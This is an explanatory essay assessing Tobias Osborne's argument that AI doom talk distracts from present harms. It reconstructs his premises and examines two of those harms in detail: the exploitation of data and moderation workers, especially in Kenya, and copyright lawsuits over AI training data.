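# Tobias Osborne's argument that AI doom talk distracts from present harms

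## What Osborne argues and what the argument assumes

The distraction argument is the claim that focusing on the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence diverts attention or action from damage that AI already does. It became common in 2023, when prominent researchers and company heads began publicly warning that AI might end humanity. Tobias Osborne, a professor of theoretical physics at Leibniz University Hannover, published a version of it in a January 2026 essay. He argues that fears of an AI doomsday let the technology industry avoid dealing with present harms such as labour exploitation, copyright infringement and environmental damage, and he urges regulation under existing laws.

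The essay's thesis is available here only in outline, so the five premises below reconstruct what anyone who holds it seems committed to. Osborne might word some of them differently or not need them.

Osborne's background is in quantum physics. According to his profile page at the Hannover research centre L3S (*Prof. Dr. Tobias J. Osborne*), he took his doctorate at the University of Queensland in 2002, taught at Royal Holloway, University of London, from 2005 and has held his chair in Hannover since 2010. He works on quantum algorithms, which are procedures for computers that exploit quantum mechanics, and co-discovered one called quantum Metropolis sampling. He also did early work on quantum machine learning and has worked with companies on industrial uses of quantum computers.

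Osborne uses AI tools in his own work. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, in *Large Language Models*, a 2026 post on the newsletter superposer, describes a seminar in which Osborne showed how to set a swarm of coding agents (AI programs that write and run code largely by themselves) to work on physics problems. Osborne compares such agents to hyperactive master's students. In the abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Quantum programming in ordinary Julia, assisted by LLM agents*, he reports that agents built most of a system that turns ordinary computer code into circuits for a quantum computer, and that tests based on physical law caught bugs that statistics on the output had missed. Some versions of the distraction argument rely on the belief that AI does not really work, but Osborne's probably does not, given how he uses it.

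### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker, in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* (2024), uses the term more broadly for grave dangers to humanity, including climate change and epidemics. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), want to narrow it to extinction because most of the discussion about AI concerns extinction. They also found that people on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

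A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. In the best-known extinction scenario, a superintelligence pursues aims its makers did not intend (misalignment), and people cannot stop it. Other scenarios do not require one. For example, a small group using AI to design a lethal pathogen would need a capable system, but not a superintelligent one.

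Here, "doom talk" means public warnings that AI may cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, whether or not those warnings are right. It includes warnings from a chief executive addressing Congress and from a campaigner who wants that executive's company shut down. "Present harms" are damage that making or using AI already does to identifiable people or to the environment. Some dangers fit neither definition. An AI-assisted attack that killed ten thousand people next year, for example, would be neither an existential catastrophe nor a present harm as of today. People who set "the future" against "the present" tend to overlook such cases.

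### Two research communities and a public quarrel

People who study what can go wrong with AI have worked for years in two communities with little contact. AI ethics deals with surveillance, discrimination by automated systems, and AI's effects on workers and the environment. AI safety deals with whether people can understand and control AI systems, and some of its members study how those systems might cause a catastrophe. The division is partly institutional. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI ethics has had two main conferences since 2018, while AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and circulates much of its newest work as preprints and blog posts. They attribute the rivalry to competition for attention and funding, and to differing views of where AI's risks come from and which ones people can address.

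Funding is a concrete example of this competition. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has spent $336 million on alignment-focused safety research. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, objects that treating superintelligence as humanity's destiny ranks it above corporate accountability and environmental limits.

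Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, to see how the two fields deal with each other. They had a language model score every paper they could get in full, from 1 to 4, on how substantively it engages with the other field and on how far it joins the two fields' concerns in one framework. They classed the 95.4 per cent that scored low on both as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 brought both sets of concerns together without engaging the other field's positions, 59 seriously tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other field's framing. The attacking papers made up 1.48 per cent of the ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of the safety papers.

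The 95.4 per cent figure needs some care because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scores do not distinguish refusal from irrelevance. A paper on making image classifiers resist tampering has no obvious reason to discuss wage theft. The scoring is also rough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' first labels matched the model's at only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their labels. Still, the count makes it unlikely that open hostility takes up much of either literature. The quarrel has mostly taken place in newspapers and magazines, where Swoboda and colleagues also found nearly all statements of the distraction argument.

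A series of public warnings in 2023 brought it there. In March Elon Musk and others signed an open letter that warned of a "profound risk" to humanity and called for a temporary halt to AI development. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, announced that he was leaving Google to criticise the industry freely. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a "global priority". More than 100 professors of AI signed it, according to Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). Executives of the companies building the systems also signed, which gave critics an opening to call the warnings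 a distraction. Within weeks the AI researcher Timnit Gebru was calling them a diversion by people who had put large sums into AI.

Warnings of AI doom had lost much of their audience by the time Osborne wrote in January 2026. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked why people had collectively stopped talking about the end of the world. Governments had also shifted their focus. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023 with the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025. This weakens any suggestion that doom talk was crowding out other subjects when Osborne wrote, although priorities set in 2023 may have persisted after media attention faded. The complaint has continued, and Ball (2026) made it again in September in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

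### Earlier statements of the argument

Much of Osborne's thesis had been in print for two years or more. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton and the March letter in a comment, *No need to wait for the future*, before the extinction statement came out. They listed environmental damage among the neglected harms and said that nobody can tell its true size because the companies do not publish the data.

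In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* argued that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine sets nations racing to develop it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, has republished that passage. The editors also complained that doom talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both harms could occur even if every warning were sincere.

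Writing in the magazine *Undark* in 2023, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, accepted that most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere but gave two reasons why the industry might welcome it anyway. First, companies need staff and money to repair present harms, whereas a response to extinction risk might amount to white papers, workshops and some donations to computer science labs. Second, a technology powerful enough to end humanity sounds like one worth buying. Calo also addressed the objection that society can attend to both kinds of risk. He wrote that it can in theory, but that money and attention are finite, as the statement's own use of the word "priority" implies.

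Alex Hanna, a sociologist who studies the labour behind AI data, and the linguist Emily Bender come closest to Osborne's list of harms. In *Scientific American*'s *AI Causes Real Harm* (2024), they write about training data stolen from artists and authors, and about gig workers who label disturbing material for poor pay. They also call many publications from corporate labs and industry-funded groups junk science, partly because outsiders cannot test claims about models whose training data the company keeps secret. They accuse "AI doomers" of citing this work to turn policymakers towards a fantasy. Kenan Malik, in *fear of democracy as fear of technology* (2024), also counts copyright theft among AI's real problems, and calls those problems social rather than existential.

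In a 2024 article for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Jecker and colleagues asked who gets to speak about AI's risks. Jecker said that technology leaders have a financial stake in AI and no training in ethics, and that most people in the industry need not worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a loan or parole. Her group added that talk of catastrophe can also hide AI's benefits, such as helping radiologists identify high-risk patients, a point other critics mostly leave out. The argument was familiar by the end of 2025, when El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, described the whole existential-risk thesis as an ideological distraction, some weeks before Osborne's essay.

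Osborne's position differs from these in its remedy and in the state of the technology when he made it. Calo asked for "meaningful guardrails" and Hanna and Bender for policy built on solid research, while Osborne points to laws already in force. Calo saw no obvious path from programs that predict the next word to a machine that could escape control, and Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to giant Magic 8 Balls and denied that they could reason. These were judgements on the models of 2023, and they fit badly with agents that can build most of a working compiler, as Osborne's did. Anyone who makes the argument in 2026 needs better grounds for setting the catastrophe aside.

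### Five premises

As a reconstruction, the argument runs as follows. The names in brackets are for ease of reference.

1. AI does serious harm now (the harm premise).
2. Doom talk takes attention or action away from that harm (the distraction premise).
3. AI companies gain by this (the gain premise).
4. The feared catastrophe does not merit the attention it gets (the catastrophe premise).
5. Existing laws could deal with the harm if authorities applied them (the law premise).

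The premise that AI is already causing harm raises a legal question. Environmental damage can be measured, but courts must decide whether training a model on a book without permission is copyright infringement. If they rule that it is lawful, the book's author may still have a grievance, but the training will not count as infringement and existing copyright law will offer no remedy.

The distraction premise is a causal claim that present harms would get more attention, or more action, if there were less doom talk. Action can continue when attention fades. For example, a newspaper may drop a story about underpaid data workers while a labour court goes on hearing their case. Researchers have run survey experiments on public attention, but these cannot show what regulators and legislators do. Calo's point about finite budgets makes the premise somewhat plausible. But Brauner and Chan argue that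 work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction threats, in which case the two concerns would compete less than Calo supposes.

The premise that companies gain from doom talk does not establish that they intend it to distract from present harms. They may profit from a diversion they never planned. They may also profit from doom talk that diverts nobody, because it advertises their product.

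Whether a possible catastrophe deserves attention depends on how many people it would kill as well as how likely it is. A one per cent chance of an event that killed all eight billion people alive would mean 80 million expected deaths, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be worth attention. Price and Connelly (2023) made this argument in *Nature and the Machines* against *Nature*'s editors, who they thought had failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. The calculation is only as good as the probability used, which critics have reason to question. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers in which Jascha Bareis and colleagues found bold and often unsubstantiated claims. But a badly supported estimate could as easily be too low as too high.

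The law premise could mean only that authorities could do a good deal with copyright, labour, environmental and liability law as they stand. It could also mean, more ambitiously, that those laws are enough and legislatures don't need to write rules specifically for AI. A call for regulation under existing laws is compatible with either reading.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument more narrowly. In their version, doom talk distracts from present harms because it raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debate while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. For each effect, they ask whether the pattern exists, whether doom talk causes it, and whether, even then, it would draw anything away from present harms. They judge the claims "largely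 unsupported", while granting that some distraction is possible. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so a sceptic may want to check their evidence with that in mind. Their test is sound regardless, because critics often observe that companies are powerful and that doom talk is common without showing that the two are connected.

Even if Swoboda and colleagues' argument succeeded completely, much of Osborne's position would still stand, because his conclusions do not all depend on the same premises.

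| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Authorities should enforce existing law against AI companies that break it | Harm; law (modest reading) |
| Doom talk has a cost for people whom AI harms now | Harm; distraction |
| Doom talk should take up less of public debate | Harm; distraction; catastrophe |
| Regulators should be wary when AI companies warn of doom | Gain |
| Governments need no AI-specific law | Law (ambitious reading); catastrophe |

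The case for enforcement is the strongest because it doesn't depend on whether doom talk distracts anyone. A novelist whose books a company copied unlawfully has the same claim whether or not the company's chief executive has ever mentioned extinction. The call for less doom talk is much easier to challenge. If the warnings don't divert anything from present harms, those harms give no reason to reduce the warnings. If they do, but the danger is real and large, some diversion may be justified.

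The premise that companies gain from doom talk is enough to justify being wary of them, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false. A firm can profit from a true warning, and many who signed the 2023 statement were academics with no company to promote. Judging whether the warning is true requires looking at the evidence for the danger.

The conclusion that governments need no AI-specific law requires the strongest assumptions. Copyright and labour law were not designed to stop a misaligned superintelligence, and liability law compensates people after an injury, which is of little use if nobody survives. Anyone who wants to rely on existing law alone must therefore also assume that the risk of such a catastrophe can safely be ignored. People can rely on existing law for present harms without assuming this. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, which publishes the proceedings of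 Canada's Parliament, a witness who warned that companies are heading for superintelligence they cannot control also wanted current harms dealt with through existing legislation and liability.

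## Labour exploitation in the making of AI

Osborne's list of present harms includes labour exploitation. In AI, the phrase usually refers to data work, in which people are paid to label, rank or filter the material that AI models learn from.

### What data workers do

Much of the work consists of short, repetitive tasks. To teach a model to recognise pedestrians, for instance, workers outline the people in thousands of street photographs. In a grimmer example from *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025), workers must sort and annotate thousands of crime scene images before a model can learn to write autopsy reports.

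After a chatbot has learned from a mass of text, workers write sample answers for it to imitate. They also compare the model's answers and pick the better one, and the developer uses these choices to adjust the model towards what people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other workers try to provoke the model into false or offensive answers so that the developer can fix them. Developers also train filters to detect material such as descriptions of child abuse, using examples that people have read and labelled.

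Content moderators remove violent and sexual posts from social networks, often for the same outsourcing firms that label data for AI. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, an American union of Google workers, counts moderation as part of making AI because chatbots learn partly from text that moderators have cleaned. That is fair up to a point, but social networks would need moderators even if nobody built chatbots. The distinction between moderation and AI work matters because the best evidence of psychological injury comes from moderators.

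### How the work reaches the worker

AI companies seldom hire data workers themselves. Microsoft, for example, runs UHRS, a platform for small tasks. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), workers reach it through outside firms such as Clickworker and Appen, which handle registration, payment and support. One Egyptian worker told the researchers that Clickworker holds each payment for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and that the worker must then wait until the start of the next month to withdraw it.

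GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi, supplies workers for Google's AI. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it employs some of them directly and takes on others through at least seven staffing firms, so two people on the same Google project can have different employers and different rights to paid leave. About a fifth of the American workers in the study were independent contractors, who have no legal right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injury at work.

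Outsourcing blurs responsibility for workers because it divides control over them. The AI company designs the task and often supplies the software, while the outsourcing firm hires, pays and dismisses the workers. If a worker falls ill, the AI company can say it never employed that person, as Meta has done in Kenya, and the outsourcing firm can say the client set the terms.

Some of AI's labour supply chains are barely visible. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* relays a report by the magazine *Rest of World* on Chinese companies that recruit and manage Kenyans through WhatsApp groups. Workers described a load of 26,000 videos per person per day, which would leave less than two seconds for each video even in a twelve-hour shift.

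### Pay and contract terms

The subject drew wide attention in January 2023, when *Time* reported that Sama, an outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi, had paid Kenyans less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Later that year, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) described moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT who were demanding that the companies take responsibility for the work's toll on them. Researchers have since surveyed data workers in other countries, and their findings on pay are more mixed.

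Raymond and colleagues surveyed Egyptians who find data work on online platforms, and received between 600 and 700 answers to most of their questions. The average worker earned $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the national average of $1.01, but only $59 a month from the platforms, compared with a minimum wage of about $147. Most of that gap is due to short hours, since the average respondent spent just over 12 hours a week on the platforms and nearly half had another job. Still, three-quarters of respondents said they depended on the platforms to pay their bills, and for many of them earnings varied greatly from month to month.

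AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30 per cent received pay for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would earn less than $12 per hour at the computer. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

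The union and its partner recruited these workers through social media and worker networks, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. Still, several respondents said in interviews that flexible hours at home let people with poor health or caring duties earn an income, and a third of all respondents reported a disability.

Some complaints allege that companies broke the law. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, cites a 2025 report in which Filipinos who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through the firm Scale AI said they earned less than the legal minimum wage. SOMO also says a platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* explains that firms in Kenya put moderators "on the bench", suspending them without pay but keeping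 them on call. These moderators cannot easily take another job.

Confidentiality agreements make all of this hard to study. One response is the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in nine countries in which data workers choose the questions and investigate their own workplaces. In *Unveiling*, for example, Berhane (2026) reports on TikTok's moderators in London. Such research can uncover practices an outsider wouldn't think to ask about, but it isn't designed to measure how common they are.

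Workers have also organised since the first Kenyan reports. More than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union in May 2023, according to *Kenya*, a timeline by BHRRC, which tracks companies' human rights records. Kenya now also has a Data Labelers Association, which Koebler (2026) describes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* as fighting underpayment. In Dublin, workers at Covalen, whose services to Meta include AI training, went on strike in January 2026. But organising carries risks. SOMO notes press reports that GlobalLogic dismissed people working on Google's Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions.

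### Psychological injury

The most detailed medical evidence comes from a lawsuit in Nairobi. Odongo (2026) reports in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety disorder or major depression in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. Of the people Kanyanya assessed, 81 per cent had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and symptoms lasted at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. Kanyanya said the main cause was the work, citing daily exposure to videos of murder, suicide and child abuse.

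A senior hospital doctor made these diagnoses, which gives them more weight than answers to a questionnaire. But the moderators' side submitted them to support its case, and people who sue over a job are likely to be the ones it hurt most. The figures therefore can't show what share of all moderators fall ill, though they make it very hard to argue that the work is harmless.

The pace may have made the injuries worse. Odongo writes that managers cut the time moderators had to review each item from 70 seconds to 50. Many had signed confidentiality agreements that kept them from telling even a therapist what they had seen. One moderator told the court that nobody at the job interview had mentioned what the work involved. Muthoni (2026) recounts in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of the first videos this man reviewed showed militants making five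 captives dig their own graves and then killing them.

All of those people moderated Facebook, but a newer case concerns AI training. In August 2026 Muthoni reported that 30 former Sama workers were suing Sama and Meta, partly over the labelling of footage from Meta's camera-equipped smart glasses. They say the material included sexual content and real violence, that they had not signed up for this work, and that Sama responded to a protest by presenting a confidentiality agreement. If the court accepts their account, the case will directly link making an AI product to the kind of exposure Kanyanya blamed for the moderators' illnesses.

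Meta, Sama and Majorel (which took over Facebook moderation from Sama in 2023) deny the moderators' claims and say that professionals looked after their mental health. Sama has said that it always followed Kenyan law, and Meta that it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading conditions", according to Sowetan's *Kenyan judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). Meta's standard only compares its partners with the rest of the industry, so a firm could meet it and still have poor conditions.

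### When is the work exploitative?

Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them. People can be exploited even when they agree to a deal and benefit from it, as when a driver charges a stranded hiker $5,000 for a lift to the nearest town. Low pay alone does not establish exploitation, because a struggling employer may pay badly without taking advantage of anyone.

The definition is hardest to apply to a job that pays more than the local average but injures the worker. Defenders of such a job can say that the worker chose it over worse ones, and that workers would lose their jobs if the companies left. The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) puts employment in Kenyan outsourcing at about 35,000 and cites a consultancy's estimate that it could reach 100,000 within three or four years. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta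 contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi when it lost a Meta contract in April 2026.

These are good reasons not to drive the companies away, but they don't justify the conditions, because the companies could keep the jobs and make them safer. The local average wage is also a poor standard for dangerous work, since it mostly reflects jobs that don't harm people's health. Deep-sea divers take serious risks, but few people would call them exploited if they know the danger, have proper equipment and earn a premium for it. If the moderators' account is true, they had no warning, little useful care and a target of 50 seconds per item, and they stayed because they needed the money. A company that could cheaply reduce such a risk, but doesn't because its workers can't afford to leave, is taking unfair advantage of them even if it pays above the average.

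By the same test, the Egyptian case is weaker. Pay there is close to the going rate, and the survey records no comparable injury. The more serious complaints concern the platforms' power over workers who depend on them. One worker recalled that the platform banned some workers after they complained together about a cut in rates.

### What labour law has achieved

Kenya's courts have become the main place to test whether a worker at the bottom of the outsourcing chain can hold the company at the top responsible. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, poor mental health support and union busting. In March 2023 more than 180 of Sama's moderators brought a second case after losing their jobs. They say Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Nothias traces both cases in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan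 Courts*.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators, but it has repeatedly lost on this point. In June 2023 the labour court judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Meta was the primary owner of the work, according to Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*. Nothias writes that the court treated Meta as the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's software, and ordered medical and psychological care for them during the case. The Court of Appeal confirmed in September 2024 that both cases could proceed. Meta and Sama then turned to the Supreme Court, but the labour court refused to wait for the outcome, as Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators’ case against Meta to proceed* reports.

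These rulings cover who may sue whom, and where, but not whether the companies broke the law. Mediation failed in 2023, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the other side of stalling. In April 2026 the court ordered a Meta executive to face cross-examination over a sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Whether that statement is true could matter a good deal, since Meta's defence rests on its distance from the workers. By then the court had joined the two cases, but nearly four years after Motaung sued, it still had not set a date for the main hearing.

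Kenyan law may be moving in the workers' favour more generally. Omelo and Nyarianya (2026), in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report that the country's trade union federation welcomed a judgment of 11 June 2026 as a step towards equal treatment for agency and permanent staff, though the federation has an interest in reading the judgment broadly. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that in November the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

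The European Union has passed two laws that bear on data work. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a worker is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. The directive could help a freelancer in Spain who labels images for a platform. It does nothing for workers in Kenya or Egypt, because it covers only work done inside the EU. It also does little for the staff of an ordinary outsourcing firm, who already have an employer, because a different company has the money and the power to change their jobs.

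The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, also from 2024, deals with that problem more directly. It obliges large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, including those outside Europe, and to act on what they find. EU lawmakers have since cut it back. It will now apply from July 2029 to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Meta is large enough to be covered. But lawmakers also removed the EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue for damages, so a moderator in Nairobi seeking compensation in Europe would have to rely on the national law of a member state.

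## Copyright infringement and training data

Chatbots learn from large amounts of text, much of it under copyright that their developers don't own. Osborne counts copyright infringement among AI's present harms, and many copyright owners have sued, alleging infringement. According to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026), AI companies had faced more than 100 lawsuits by June 2026, most of them over copyright. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counts eight new AI copyright suits that month.

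Infringement, however, is a legal conclusion that somebody copied a protected work without permission and that no exception excused the copying. Courts have reached that conclusion about some of what AI companies do, but not all of it.

### Where the copying happens

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, such as the sentences of a novel, but not facts, ideas or style. Anyone may write about a boarding school for wizards, but copying chapters of *Harry Potter* requires permission or a legal exception.

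A developer may copy those chapters at four points. It collects them by downloading web pages, scanning printed books or taking files from a pirate library (a website that offers books without the copyright owners' permission). It stores them, sometimes for years and for purposes other than training. During training, software copies the text into memory, cuts it into short pieces and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model gets better at predicting the next piece. The finished model may then reproduce a passage in an answer to a user.

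A model can memorise parts of its training texts, even though it does not keep them as files. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely various models were to continue extracts from books word for word. The largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel.

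The law may treat downloading a book, training on it and reproducing it differently because they do different damage. A company that downloads a pirated novel avoids paying for a copy. A chatbot that recites the novel could replace it for some readers. A model that has only learned how thrillers work does neither, although it may help people write thrillers that compete with the original. A company can therefore have a good defence for one step and no defence for another.

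### A pirated novel in an American court

The US Copyright Act has no specific rule on AI training. Developers rely on fair use, the defence that also lets a reviewer quote from a book. A judge weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds a new purpose or character
2. the nature of the work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones
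3. how much of the work the defendant copied, and how important that part was
4. the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value

Judges weigh the four fair use factors without a formula. Novels are creative and developers copy them whole, so the nature of the work and the amount copied tend to favour the novelist. But judges may excuse copying a whole work if the purpose requires it, and most AI cases depend mainly on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market.

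In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on cases very similar to that of a developer who downloads a thriller from a pirate library, keeps the file, trains a chatbot on it and sells access.

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, since the model learned from the books to produce different text. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and destroy the originals. But Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explained that the ruling did not excuse building a library from pirated books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and using some of them later to train a model did not make the library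 lawful.

That left Anthropic facing a trial over damages. American law lets the owner of a registered work claim between $750 and $30,000 without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages for the roughly 482,000 books in the case could have totalled from about $360 million to $72 billion, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval to Anthropic's settlement in July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The payment per book is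 four times the legal minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. Copyright owners who had not registered their books in time got nothing, which excluded many of the books in the pirate libraries. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

In the other case, Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and 11 other authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but thought that developers would often need permission to train on copyrighted work. His main concern was market dilution, because a model trained on novels can flood the market with competing novels even if none of them copies a sentence. But the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that this was happening to them. No one could get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of their books, though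 the evidence on memorisation might have been very different for *Harry Potter*.

The judges disagreed about piracy and competition, both of which would matter to the thriller writer. Alsup treated the pirate download as a wrong in itself, whereas Chhabria judged it together with the training it served. Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competition to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child who learns to write cannot turn out countless books with almost no effort.

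Chhabria is right about the economics, but it is less clear that copyright law protects authors from this kind of competition. A thriller writer has no claim against a rival who learned from her books without copying them, however well the rival's books sell. Higher courts would have to decide that the scale of AI changes this. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out, both judges ruled on the evidence in front of them, so authors with better evidence could still win.

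### The first appeal

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence was a startup whose software answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, the software's training material included headnotes from Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Anyone can copy court opinions for free, but Westlaw's editors write the headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment.

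In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left the question of fair use for a jury, but Bibas (2025) ruled for Thomson Reuters. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes to build a direct competitor, which the court considered "minimally transformative at best". It made little difference that Ross's customers never saw the headnotes. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, notes that the ruling covers 2,243 headnotes and that Ross had closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

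Copyright owners and their critics read the decision differently. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a phrasing if there are very few ways to express the idea, as may be the case when someone summarises a point of law in a sentence.

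The decision does not settle the chatbot cases. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to say this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expected to test its reasoning in such cases almost at once. The reasoning probably helps newspapers more than novelists, because a chatbot that answers questions about the news provides a service close to a newspaper's. The dispute may also continue, since Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

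### The case against OpenAI

A case before Judge Sidney Stein in New York tests chatbot training more directly. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, explains that the case combines about a dozen suits, including those that the Authors Guild and *The New York Times* brought in late 2023. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training was fair use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works.

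OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works instead of reproducing them. The publishers call this unlicensed copying that produces competing products. The 56 briefs Stein has accepted from outsiders do not divide neatly between creators and technology companies. Hendrix lists the American Library Association and Authors Alliance among OpenAI's supporters, while the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the publishers.

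The US government has sided with OpenAI. In a filing on 1 September, the Justice Department argued that training is highly transformative and that judges should assess it separately from any infringing output, according to law professor Matthew Sag in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. Sag thinks the department mostly got this right. The department also called market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory because it treats non-infringing works as harmful, according to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026) in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*.

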